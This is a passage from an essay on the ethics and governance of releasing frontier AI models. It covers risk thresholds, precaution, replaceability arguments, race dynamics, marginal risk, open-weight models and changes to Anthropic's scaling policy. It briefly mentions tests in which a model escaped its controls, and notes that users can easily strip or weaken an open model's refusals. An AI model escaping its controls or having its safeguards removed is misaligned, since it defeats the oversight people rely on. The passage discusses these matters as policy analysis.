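Koessler and her co-authors propose that developers set risk thresholds, which state how likely and how severe a harm may be. Most companies instead use capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. But capability is only a stand-in for risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well society is defended.

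Their procedure has three steps:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable, for example a certain increase in the yearly probability of an attack that kills a given number of people.
2. Work out how a model might lead to that harm, and find the level of capability at which the risk would become too high without further safeguards.
3. Make that level the capability threshold, and mainly use it to decide about actual models.

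They want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They also think regulators would have more legitimacy than companies to set the thresholds.

Two years later, little of this had happened. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers still relied on capability thresholds and often left out safety margins, which the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires. A safety margin allows for the chance that tests missed an ability or that users will get around a safeguard. The paper adds that developers rarely explain how they combine separate risks into an overall judgement.

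*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gives some idea of how far AI may be from the standards of other industries. The experts assessed 24 risks, assuming that companies and governments adopt cost-effective safeguards. They still gave every risk more than a 5% probability of a catastrophic outcome, and gave five of the risks more than 10%. According to the paper, many risk frameworks would treat a 10% probability over five years as intolerable.

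That works out at about 2% a year, or 2,000 times ONR's upper limit for accidents that kill 100 people. The comparison is rough, because the experts were judging the whole field of AI rather than a single release, and they may well have been too pessimistic. But even if they overestimated the risk tenfold, it would still be 200 times the limit.

### Why developers can't apply a ceiling mechanically

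Aviation regulators could start from decades of accident records, but nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. A developer also can't release a model repeatedly to measure how often disaster follows, so it has to rely on tests, expert opinion and guesses about what criminals will do.

Risk estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose a developer estimates the risk of disaster at 1 in 10 million, below a ceiling of 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its analysis has missed something important and the true risk is 1 in 1,000. That possibility alone adds 1 in 100,000 to the total risk, which is ten times the ceiling. Hansson argues that, for someone who isn't an expert, the chance that the experts are mistaken may be the largest part of the risk.

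A strict ceiling also gives developers a reason to underestimate risk. Koessler and her co-authors suggest having different outside assessors judge separate steps toward harm, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no one can easily skew the overall estimate. This should reduce bias, but it can't make up for missing evidence.

Rough numbers can still show that a release fails. Suppose experts put the risk in the original example between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The expected deaths then range from 10 to 1,000, so the cost-benefit test could go either way. But the release exceeds the ceiling of 1 in a million across the whole range, because even the lowest estimate is ten times that limit. Showing that a release passes is much harder, since it requires confidence that the risk is tiny.

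The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does not apply its numerical risk limits automatically, and they have no legal status of their own. The law requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing them until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. ONR also expects operators to offset uncertainty with conservative assumptions, and it does not accept that a heightened risk is justified just because it is brief. An AI developer could adopt these principles without knowing the exact probability of a disaster.

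### Does precaution settle the matter?

If nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe, perhaps the developer should not release the model until it can show that the risk is small. Häggström puts this burden of proof on developers, and Hansson's discussion of scientific evidence gives some support. Scientists rightly demand strong proof before they accept that a chemical is harmful, but a regulator may have good reason to restrict it sooner. Similarly, someone who has checked that a revolver is empty may say they know it is unloaded, and still object when a friend points it at their head and offers to pull the trigger.

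Taken literally, though, precaution rules out too much. Häggström notes that crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe. Nobody can prove otherwise, but that is no reason to stay indoors. So applying precaution requires some positive evidence of danger, such as a test in which a model helped people plan an attack or escaped its controls. But deciding how much evidence is enough means judging, at least roughly, how likely the danger is, so precaution doesn't avoid the problem of uncertain probabilities.

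Withholding the model can also kill people. In the example, 500 people would die without it. A developer that guards only against the disaster neglects these people.

Ziosi and colleagues mention an alternative called robust decision making, which planners use for climate risks. They test each option against many possible futures, rather than settling on one probability, and look for an option that does tolerably well in most of them. Suppose the developer in the example could limit the release to vetted hospitals. This would save 300 lives instead of 500 and reduce the chance of disaster to one-twentieth of what it was. The table shows lives saved minus expected deaths.

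| Option | If the original risk is 1 in 100,000 | If it is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| General release | 490 | −500 |
| Limited release | About 300 | 250 |
| No release | 0 | 0 |

General release is best if the optimists are right, but limited release does well either way. If the pessimists are right, limited release would still exceed the ceiling of 1 in a million, so the developer would need to reduce the risk further. Ziosi and colleagues caution that the method is largely untested for frontier AI, and it can only compare futures that somebody has thought of.

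Precaution is most persuasive as a rule about who has to produce evidence. If credible signs suggest that a release could cause an irreversible disaster, the developer should have to show that its safeguards are adequate, rather than critics having to prove that the safeguards will fail. While the developer gathers that evidence, it should look for a narrower release that keeps most of the benefit.

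### What safeguards change morally

Safeguards can change whether a release meets several standards at once. If better classifiers cut the chance of disaster in the example from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, expected deaths fall from 100 to one, and the release meets the ceiling. This reduction in risk is a strong moral reason to add safeguards, and a developer that has done so deserves some credit.

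Safety controls also show care. Endörfer discusses the philosopher Rahul Kumar's view that people may impose the risks of air travel if airlines follow proper standards of care and anyone injured has a claim to compensation. A developer that tests its safeguards thoroughly and repairs them quickly at least partly meets the standard of care. A developer that ignores a known jailbreak fails to meet it, even if nobody exploits the jailbreak.

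A developer that imposes a risk for profit has a separate obligation to pay for the harm if it happens, however unlikely it was. Endörfer objects that the ex ante view can't explain why the victim should be compensated for the whole injury. If the complaint concerns only a 1 in a million risk, someone who loses an arm worth a million dollars in damages would seem to be owed one dollar, which he rightly finds callous. A developer could cover the damage from a small cyberattack, through insurance if necessary. After a disaster that killed a million people, the company would probably be bankrupt, and no payment could compensate the dead.

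Safeguards can reduce a risk, but they don't mean that the people exposed to it have agreed to it. A customer who accepts the terms of service accepts some risk for themselves, but can't accept it on behalf of a neighbour who has never heard of the model. A classifier also doesn't give that neighbour a share of the benefits or a say in the decision. Even a developer that has made the risk small and taken proper care can still owe the people exposed to it an explanation of why they should bear it at all.

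## Does it matter that someone else will soon release a similar model?

The hypothetical release that might kill a million people rested on the assumption that no rival would have created the same risk anyway. AI companies often doubt that. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the others kept going, according to *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026).

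This is an appeal to replaceability. Applied to a release, the argument goes like this:

1. If this company holds its model back, a rival will soon release one with the same abilities.
2. The harm will therefore happen either way, and releasing first adds little to it.
3. A company is responsible only for the difference its own decision makes.
4. This company is more careful than its rivals, so things will go better if its model comes first.
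5. The company may therefore release the model now.

### Will a rival really release the same thing?

Replaceability was once a central idea at the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations may not save 100 extra lives, because another surgeon might have performed most of them. But *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (Todd, 2015) gives the idea less weight, because when somebody turns down a skilled job, there is often no suitable substitute and the job stays empty.

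Only a few companies can build frontier models, so if one holds back a model, a similar one might not be available elsewhere. But a company that expects a rival to match it within months will often be right. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes how OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek announced comparable models in early 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic pulled ahead a few months later, and DeepSeek was soon close behind again.

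A company can't be certain that a rival will release a similar model. Suppose the company in the earlier example thinks there is an 80% chance that a rival will release an equivalent model on the same day. Its own release then makes a difference only in the other 20% of cases, so the expected deaths it adds fall from 100 to 20. But the rival's model would save lives too, so the expected lives saved by the company's release fall from 500 to 100. The benefits are still five times the harms. A company that discounts the harms because a rival would have caused them anyway should therefore discount the benefits in the same way. If a release does more harm than good, the chance that a rival will release a similar model makes it less harmful on balance, but doesn't make it beneficial.

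How soon the rival will release also matters. If the rival is three months behind, releasing first gives criminals three more months with the model, when defenders are least prepared. If the rival is only a week behind, the public loses very little when the company waits a week.

A company that releases early because its rival is about to may also be the reason the rival is hurrying. Qi mentions that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "Code Red" in December 2025 after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important tests, and moved staff and money to speed up OpenAI's response.

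### Glover on making no difference

If a rival is certain to release a similar model, a developer might argue that its own release makes no difference. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 essay, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (published in Polish as Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but correctly points out that someone else will take the job if he refuses. If that excuse works, it also works for a hired killer, since somebody else can always be found to do the killing. Yet Glover thinks it is hard to refute, especially for people who judge actions by their consequences.

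Glover separates the argument that someone else will do it anyway from the excuse that one's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 plates. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but all the villagers go hungry again. Glover concludes that when harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for a share of it, even if nobody can detect that share.

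Some AI harms, such as online fraud, grow with every poorly protected model. Others barely increase after the first release. Once the instructions for a particular weapon are on the internet, a second copy adds almost nothing, just as an extra vote for a candidate who has already won doesn't change the result.

Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of lecture notes on the essay, includes a student's objection that a person's share may be so small that it hardly counts as wrong. The objection is reasonable for one driver's part in the smog over Los Angeles, but much less convincing for one of perhaps five frontier AI companies.

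Glover's better answer to the scientist is to look at side effects. By refusing, the scientist can do more useful research, make weapons work less respectable among his colleagues, and campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some side effects reinforce themselves, which Glover calls spirals. For example, when people sell a currency, others lose confidence in it and sell too. He admits that side effects won't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers might do little good by refusing, while a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell could do a lot. The leading AI companies are much more like Russell, because competitors, legislators and their own staff all watch what they do.

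Some people would refuse the job whatever the side effects. Glover discusses Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's idea that a lie may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover is suspicious of this idea because avoiding personal involvement in wrongdoing may harm other people. Likewise, if releasing an AI model early really would prevent a much worse release, a company shouldn't refuse just so it can say it took no part.

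### Later replies to Glover's puzzle

Consequentialists hold that only results matter. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, points out that they want to condemn acts that together cause great harm, but can condemn a single act only if it makes a difference. His solution, as Pinkert (2015) explains in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)*, is to judge an act by its expected consequences when the person doesn't know whether it will matter. A 20% chance of adding to the harm then counts, as it did in the calculation above. But Kagan thinks consequentialists should accept that people act rightly if they know they can't improve the outcome.

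Pinkert disagrees, and gives an example in which Ann and Ben each run a factory on a river. Each factory employs 100 people, and another 100 people fish downstream for a living. Waste from either factory would kill all the fish. A factory that switches to clean production while the other pollutes will go out of business. If both pollute, 200 people keep their livelihoods, and if both produce cleanly, all 300 do. If only one switches, its workers lose their jobs and the fish still die, so only 100 people keep their livelihoods.

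Suppose Ann and Ben would each pollute whatever the other did, and both know this. Neither can do any good by switching to clean production alone. Pinkert agrees that neither should switch, but he still criticizes them as uncooperative, because each ought to be someone who would produce cleanly if the other did. He makes a similar point about arms dealers who supply a warlord. Each dealer knows that another would make the sale, but that doesn't excuse any of them.

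Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, goes further and argues that you can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. If she is right, a company can help cause a harm that would have happened anyway. One might hesitate to rely much on this view, because it leaves open how much blame such help deserves. Pinkert's answer is more useful for AI companies because it implies that they should find out whether their rivals would wait, and be ready to wait with them.

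### Does it help if the careful company goes first?

The argument that a careful company should go first is weaker if a rival will release a similar model anyway. If the rival's model has weak safeguards, criminals can switch to it as soon as it comes out. The careful company's release doesn't prevent this, and it makes the first of the two models available sooner.

Going first helps only if it changes what happens later. Customers might stay with the safer product, leaving the rival with less revenue to spend on its next model. Defenders might use the careful company's model to repair their systems before a careless company releases a similar one. Or companies might copy one another's safety practices in a "race to the top". These effects are possible, but a company that relies on them is claiming that its release makes a large difference, so it can't also argue that the release makes no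 difference.

### Marginal risk and the ratchet

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people could already do with other tools and models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed the idea for open-weight models, which they compared with closed models and with older technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their assessment:

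1. Specify the threat, such as a particular type of cyberattack.
2. Work out how large the risk is without open models.
3. Work out which defences already exist.
4. Present evidence of the risk that the release would add.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven common types of misuse and found that most earlier studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. For example, researchers might show that a chatbot explains how to make something dangerous but not check whether a search engine does so equally well.

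Considering whether someone else will soon release a similar model is a sensible way to ask whether holding one back would protect anyone. But every release adds to what people "could already do", and companies judge the next release against that baseline. Each release therefore makes the following one look like a smaller step, and nothing moves the baseline back.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies release any model that raises the risk of a major attack by no more than 10% over the models already available. Four companies release six models each in a year, and every model raises the risk by the full 10%. After 24 releases, the risk is nearly ten times what it was (1.1 to the power of 24), although every company followed the rule and none of them decided to accept an increase that large.

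A fixed baseline prevents later releases from making a dangerous ability look normal. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, which concerns models that could replace scarce human experts. A footnote suggests judging the need for those experts by imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A company might reasonably use both tests, the moving baseline to judge how much it can achieve by holding back one model and the fixed one to judge how much risk the industry has added in total.

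### What safety frameworks allow when rivals are careless

Some companies' safety frameworks take their rivals' behaviour into account. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would do so only if it confirmed that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledged the adjustment, judged that the adjustment did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and kept its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

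The conditions are better than nothing, and the public acknowledgement is particularly useful. But the test of overall risk counts only the risk that a company's own decision adds, so safeguards can weaken from one company to the next. If a rival's model has already made attacks easy, OpenAI could find that weakening the safeguards on its own model adds little risk. The next company could then use the same reasoning about OpenAI's model.

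*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 announcement as its framework.

Anthropic's policy now separates what the company will do regardless of what competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

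Some commitments in an appendix depend on competitors. They mainly concern "highly capable" models, which can roughly automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
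| Strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a clearly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Matching careful competitors is close to what Pinkert asks of Ann and Ben. But Anthropic's commitments to delay require clear evidence that nobody is about to catch up, or strong evidence about safeguards at every rival company, and it will seldom have either in a close race. The commitments therefore usually won't apply when the pressure to hurry is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but that is a much weaker promise.

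In its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research institute GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. But it worries that other companies will use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own, which would be an example of the spirals Glover describes.

### Why two careful companies might both rush

An invented game shows how companies can end up rushing even if they would all prefer to wait. Two developers each choose between releasing a model hastily and testing it before release. Coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 4, and a tie is worth 7 to each. Each hasty release lowers both developers' payoffs by 3 because of expected harm, such as attacks on their customers or damage to the industry's reputation. Each tested release lowers both payoffs by 0.6.

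| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | 5.8 each | Company 0.4, rival 6.4 |
| **Company rushes** | Company 6.4, rival 0.4 | 1 each |

If both companies test, each gets 7 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 5.8. If both rush, each gets 7 − 3 − 3 = 1. Each would prefer that they both test. But if the rival tests, the company gets 6.4 by rushing instead of 5.8, and if the rival rushes, it gets 1 instead of 0.4. Rushing is better by 0.6 either way, so both rush and end up with 1.

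If a hasty release carries a penalty of more than 0.6, testing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. A penalty this small is enough because the developers in this game already bear much of the harm. In reality, most of the harm would fall on other people, so developers would be more tempted to rush.

In this game, a belief in replaceability can also strengthen a company's reason to rush when its rival does. Suppose that once one hasty model is out, any further release adds no harm. A company whose rival rushes then gets 7 − 3 = 4 by rushing too, but only 4 − 3 = 1 by testing, so rushing in reply gains it 3 instead of 0.6. With a penalty for rushing of, say, 2, a company whose rival tests gets 10 − 3 − 2 = 5 by rushing, less than the 5.8 from testing. If the rival rushes, rushing is worth 4 − 2 = 2, more than the 1 from testing. Each company therefore does best by matching what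 it expects the other to do. They could cooperate by testing, but only if each has good reason to trust the other.

### Formal models of the race

The best-known formal model is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Teams differ in skill, and each chooses how much care to take, though taking more care slows its progress. The winner's care determines the chance of disaster. Teams may also dislike one another, in which case they value a rival's safe victory less than their own.

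In this model, more teams and greater hostility between them can both increase the danger, especially when cutting corners helps a team more than skill does. The danger can also grow as teams learn more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to take less care. The model treats the race as a single contest with one winner, which poorly describes companies that release a new AI system every few months.

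Qi's preprint from March 2026 is about the timing of a release. Two firms start developing at the same moment, and their models improve with time, but more and more slowly. Whoever releases first gets a share α of the market, which is more than half. A firm's profit is

e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) × market share,

where t is the release date, q(t) is the model's quality by then, v is what that quality is worth to customers, and r is the rate at which later profits lose value. Waiting improves the product, but it also postpones the income and risks letting the rival go first.

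In a version where quality is 1 − e^(−t), with t in years, and r is 10% a year, a firm without a rival would release after about 2.4 years. If there is a rival and the first to release gets 60% of the market, going first becomes as profitable as coming second after about 0.7 years. If the first gets 70%, that falls to about 0.4 years. Each firm fears that the other will release just before it does, so the first release comes many months earlier than it would without a rival.

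Qi concludes that both firms release at this early date, but that doesn't quite follow from the formulas. If the leader gets a 70% share, a firm that releases at 0.4 years, at the same time as its rival, earns about 0.15. It would earn about 0.21 by letting its rival go first and releasing a better model later. A sounder conclusion is that one firm releases too early and the other may wait. In Qi's model, even a firm with no rival would release sooner than is best for society, because it ignores harm to other people.

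Qi's model also assumes that harm falls as an AI model's quality rises, and that a perfect model does no harm. This fits harm from faults and unfinished safeguards, but not from misuse, since a better model can also be a better weapon. Qi claims that compulsory waiting periods make releases worse, because firms declare their models finished sooner to get into the queue. That result holds only if firms can't improve a model while they wait, for example by testing and repairing its safeguards.

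### The unilateralist's curse

A harmful release can happen even if no company is greedy or afraid of its rivals. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described one way this can happen, which they called the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people who all want what is best for everyone could each take some action alone, and each makes an independent, imperfect estimate of whether the action would do good. The action happens if even one of them thinks it would, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic person in the group.

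Suppose five companies have the same model, and releasing it would do more harm than good. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that release is safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten companies, it is about 65%. These figures are only illustrative, because real companies read the same research and often have the same commercial bias, so their estimates aren't fully independent.

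One remedy is for each company to treat the others' restraint as evidence. If four competent rivals are all holding back a similar model, the fifth should consider whether they have noticed a risk it missed. This can go too far, because one nervous company shouldn't be able to block a good release forever. Still, "someone will release it anyway" may be true simply because there are many companies and one of them is bound to misjudge the risk. That isn't a reason to think the release is a good idea, or to be the company that makes the mistake.

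### Open-weight models and how far they lag

The argument that someone else will soon release a similar model is most persuasive when that model will be open-weight. Once anyone can download a model with a particular dangerous ability, classifiers and identity checks on a closed model do little to keep that ability from criminals. A closed developer's safeguards can therefore protect the public only for about as long as open models lag behind closed ones.

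Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed models in 2024, depending on the task. The gap had narrowed by mid-2025. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind the strongest public models. An open model that writes essays as well as the leading model may still be much worse at breaking into computers, so a company that wants to rely on the lag should measure it for the dangerous ability in question.

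Ben Brooks argued in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) that developers should release frontier models openly. He objected to an emerging habit of openly releasing only models that are already behind. OpenAI, for example, released its open model GPT-OSS two days before the stronger, closed GPT-5. Brooks fears that workers, small businesses and public agencies will come to depend on a few companies for a technology they can't inspect or adapt. He wants governments to permit open models by default, and to restrict them only on good evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Other defences, such as controls on the ingredients of weapons, would remain. If necessary, he would accept compulsory outside testing before release.

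Brooks concedes that users can sometimes remove a model's refusals very easily and that a developer may be unable to withdraw the model. He thought this tolerable in August 2025 because even the best models gave criminals only a negligible advantage. It is no longer safe to assume the advantage is negligible. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI judged that its model, if suitably equipped, could discover new vulnerabilities and work out attacks on many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. By Brooks's standard, this kind of evidence could justify a restriction.

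Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because later controls can't make up for a mistake. Their conclusion is somewhat more credible because their co-authors include staff of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open weights itself. They also point out that users can accidentally weaken a model's refusals when they adapt it, even with harmless training data.

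If a closed model can plan cyberattacks but its safeguards usually block such requests, an open model with the same skill adds a lot of risk, because criminals can use that skill without the safeguards. A developer should therefore measure an open model's marginal risk against what criminals can actually get, and should test the model after experts have tried to remove its refusals. If it still adds little risk, there is a good case for publishing it, given the benefits for research, privacy and competition.

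The claim that a careful developer should release first is weakest for open-weight models, because most of the developer's safeguards stop working once the weights are public. A developer of a closed model that expects an open equivalent in six months has a better reason to act early, but mainly by giving defenders access, so that they can use those months to fix the vulnerabilities the open model will be able to exploit.

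## Does responsible leadership justify going first?

A careful company that wants to go first is claiming that its lead will change what others do. Company leaders make three versions of this claim, often without distinguishing them. The first is that rivals may copy the standards of whichever company leads. The second is that a leading company may have more influence over laws and safety research. The third is that a democratic country may need to reach powerful AI before an authoritarian one does.

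"Going first" is also ambiguous, because it can mean building the strongest model or releasing one before rivals do. A company can build the strongest model and keep it internal for months, or launch first while a rival has a better model it hasn't released. All three claims support building strong models more than releasing them ahead of rivals.

| Claim | What would have to be true | What it would support |
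|---|---|---|
| Rivals copy the leader's standards | Staff or customers reward good practices, rivals can afford to copy them, and the practices are good enough | Building models near the frontier and publishing how their safeguards work |
| A leader shapes laws and research | Lawmakers and researchers depend on the leader, and it uses its influence well even when that costs it money | Building strong models and sharing them with some outside researchers |
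| A democracy should lead | An authoritarian state is close behind, a delay would let it catch up, and the leading country uses its lead to reduce the risks | Building first somewhere in the democratic world, and guarding chips and weights |

### How the race to the top works

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how he thinks a "race to the top" on safety happens. Many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because nobody has to order a company to change.

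Suppose three engineers turn down a job at one AI company and explain that they prefer a rival that lets outsiders test its models. The company's managers see that they are losing recruits, so they invite outside testers too. The rival has now lost its recruiting advantage and needs another such practice to stand out.

Amodei denies that the race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". The engineers in the example cared about testing, and they would have cared just as much if the company had launched a month after its rival. The race to the top is therefore a reason to adopt and publicise good practices, but not in itself a reason to release a model first.

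Amodei also admits that while the leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, being ahead speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that a company that is behind can still raise standards, but less powerfully. So the benefit of being first is only the extra influence, which has to be weighed against the acceleration.

For illustration, suppose that one company's lead causes its rivals to adopt a good safeguard three months sooner, but the pressure to catch up also makes them build dangerous models four months sooner. The safeguard then arrives one month later relative to the danger, even though every company has adopted it. Both numbers would be very hard to measure in the real industry, and anyone who says that leading does net good is guessing at both.

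Good researchers are less likely to join a company that falls far behind, and a safeguard that works on a weak model may not work on a strong one. These are reasons to stay close to the frontier, which several companies can do at once.

### Which practices have spread?

The best evidence for a race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By early 2026, GovAI counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with similar frameworks, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require them.

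In the post announcing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) says its example encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. It probably deserves some of the credit, but governments were also pushing for them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. The frameworks also vary in strength, and Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave out safety margins.

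The evidence that classifiers have spread is less clear. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers on both requests and answers. Nine months later, it wrote that "some companies" had added similar classifiers for biological weapons, but it didn't name the companies or compare how well the classifiers worked.

In February 2026, Anthropic introduced risk reports, in which it gives its overall judgement of the risk from its models and explains why it thinks going ahead is justified. GovAI wrote soon afterwards that no other frontier company explained such decisions in a structured way.

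The fastest response came in September 2026, after Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access. According to Grech's *Dario Is Right* (2026), Sam Altman announced within hours that OpenAI would do the same. This was only a promise, but Altman might not have made it that day without Amodei's.

On this evidence, documents and promises spread quickly, while more burdensome practices spread slowly or leave less evidence. This is unsurprising because a framework places little burden on a company until it requires the company to stop something. A race to the top may therefore be a good way to increase transparency but a poor way to encourage restraint.

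Loopholes can spread too. In October 2024 Anthropic allowed itself to lower its requirements if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Six months later OpenAI announced that it might also adjust its requirements in response to careless rivals. OpenAI may not have copied Anthropic, but an exception is easier to defend when a company with a reputation for responsibility has already made it.

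### How Anthropic's promise to hold back changed

Anthropic's policy is the best test of whether a leader's standards survive competition, because Anthropic wrote it partly to set an example.

| Version | When Anthropic said it would hold back |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | It would pause training if its models outran its safety procedures, with a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency" |
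| 2.0, October 2024 | It would not train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but might lower its requirements if a rival was passing the same threshold without equivalent ones |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The same promise, but the security standard it was about to apply no longer covered sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause; it would delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
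| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, with a statement that it might also pause in other situations |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, but with one disputed case left out of the definition of the models that trigger a delay |

The original wording of Anthropic's safety commitment was fairly strong. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic saying that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

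Many people took this to be binding, despite the exceptions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post explaining the 2026 rewrite from Anthropic's side, accepts responsibility for that impression. One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus was tied so that he couldn't give in to the Sirens.

Competition was the main reason Anthropic gave for dropping the promise, but it wasn't the only one. Its models had passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finished, stronger models were available. Some of the security it had in mind for later models was also more than any company could achieve alone.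 GovAI also points out that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

The rewrite also added some checks. Anthropic promised to keep its existing protections whatever its rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models make its own contribution look small. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

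But the July revision shows how much Anthropic's promises to delay can depend on a definition. They apply only once a model crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic decided that a model would not cross it if AI tools made research much faster while other sources of progress dwindled, leaving the overall pace steady. It chose this definition because it wants to detect the start of runaway improvement. That reasoning is sensible, but AI could be doing a very large share of the research before any promise to delay applies.

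In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic basically gave up on hard commitments, but that breaking them openly was better than breaking them silently later. Both points seem right. A company deserves some credit for admitting that it has weakened a promise, but it can't keep claiming credit for the stronger one.

The episode also shows a problem with leading by example. A company that believes it must stay ahead to influence others can't easily set an example by stopping, even though that example would matter most if safeguards fell behind.

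### Is the top high enough?

A race to the top helps only if the winning standard is good enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that it isn't. He says Amodei has to assume that competent work and moderate caution can reduce the risks of AI to an acceptable level, and that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models in practice, but he worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. By competing at the frontier, Anthropic starts two races, one to build superintelligence and one to adopt good safety practices. If even the best practices are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, getting every company to adopt them does little to make up for building it sooner. Amodei admits that a company can encourage good practices from second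 place, so Anthropic could get much of the benefit without leading.

He also has a smaller worry about recruitment. Job candidates at Anthropic may say they care about whatever practice it is known for, to seem like a good fit. Rivals would then get an exaggerated idea of what matters to recruits. He thinks the effects are usually good, but companies could end up copying practices that sound responsible instead of ones that reduce risk.

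Being the best available developer can't justify a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable, just as the safest airline in a country with terrible airlines isn't necessarily safe to fly with. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough. Still, if several companies are going to build superintelligence anyway, it is better that they all have classifiers, outside testers and decent security, even if these safeguards are inadequate.

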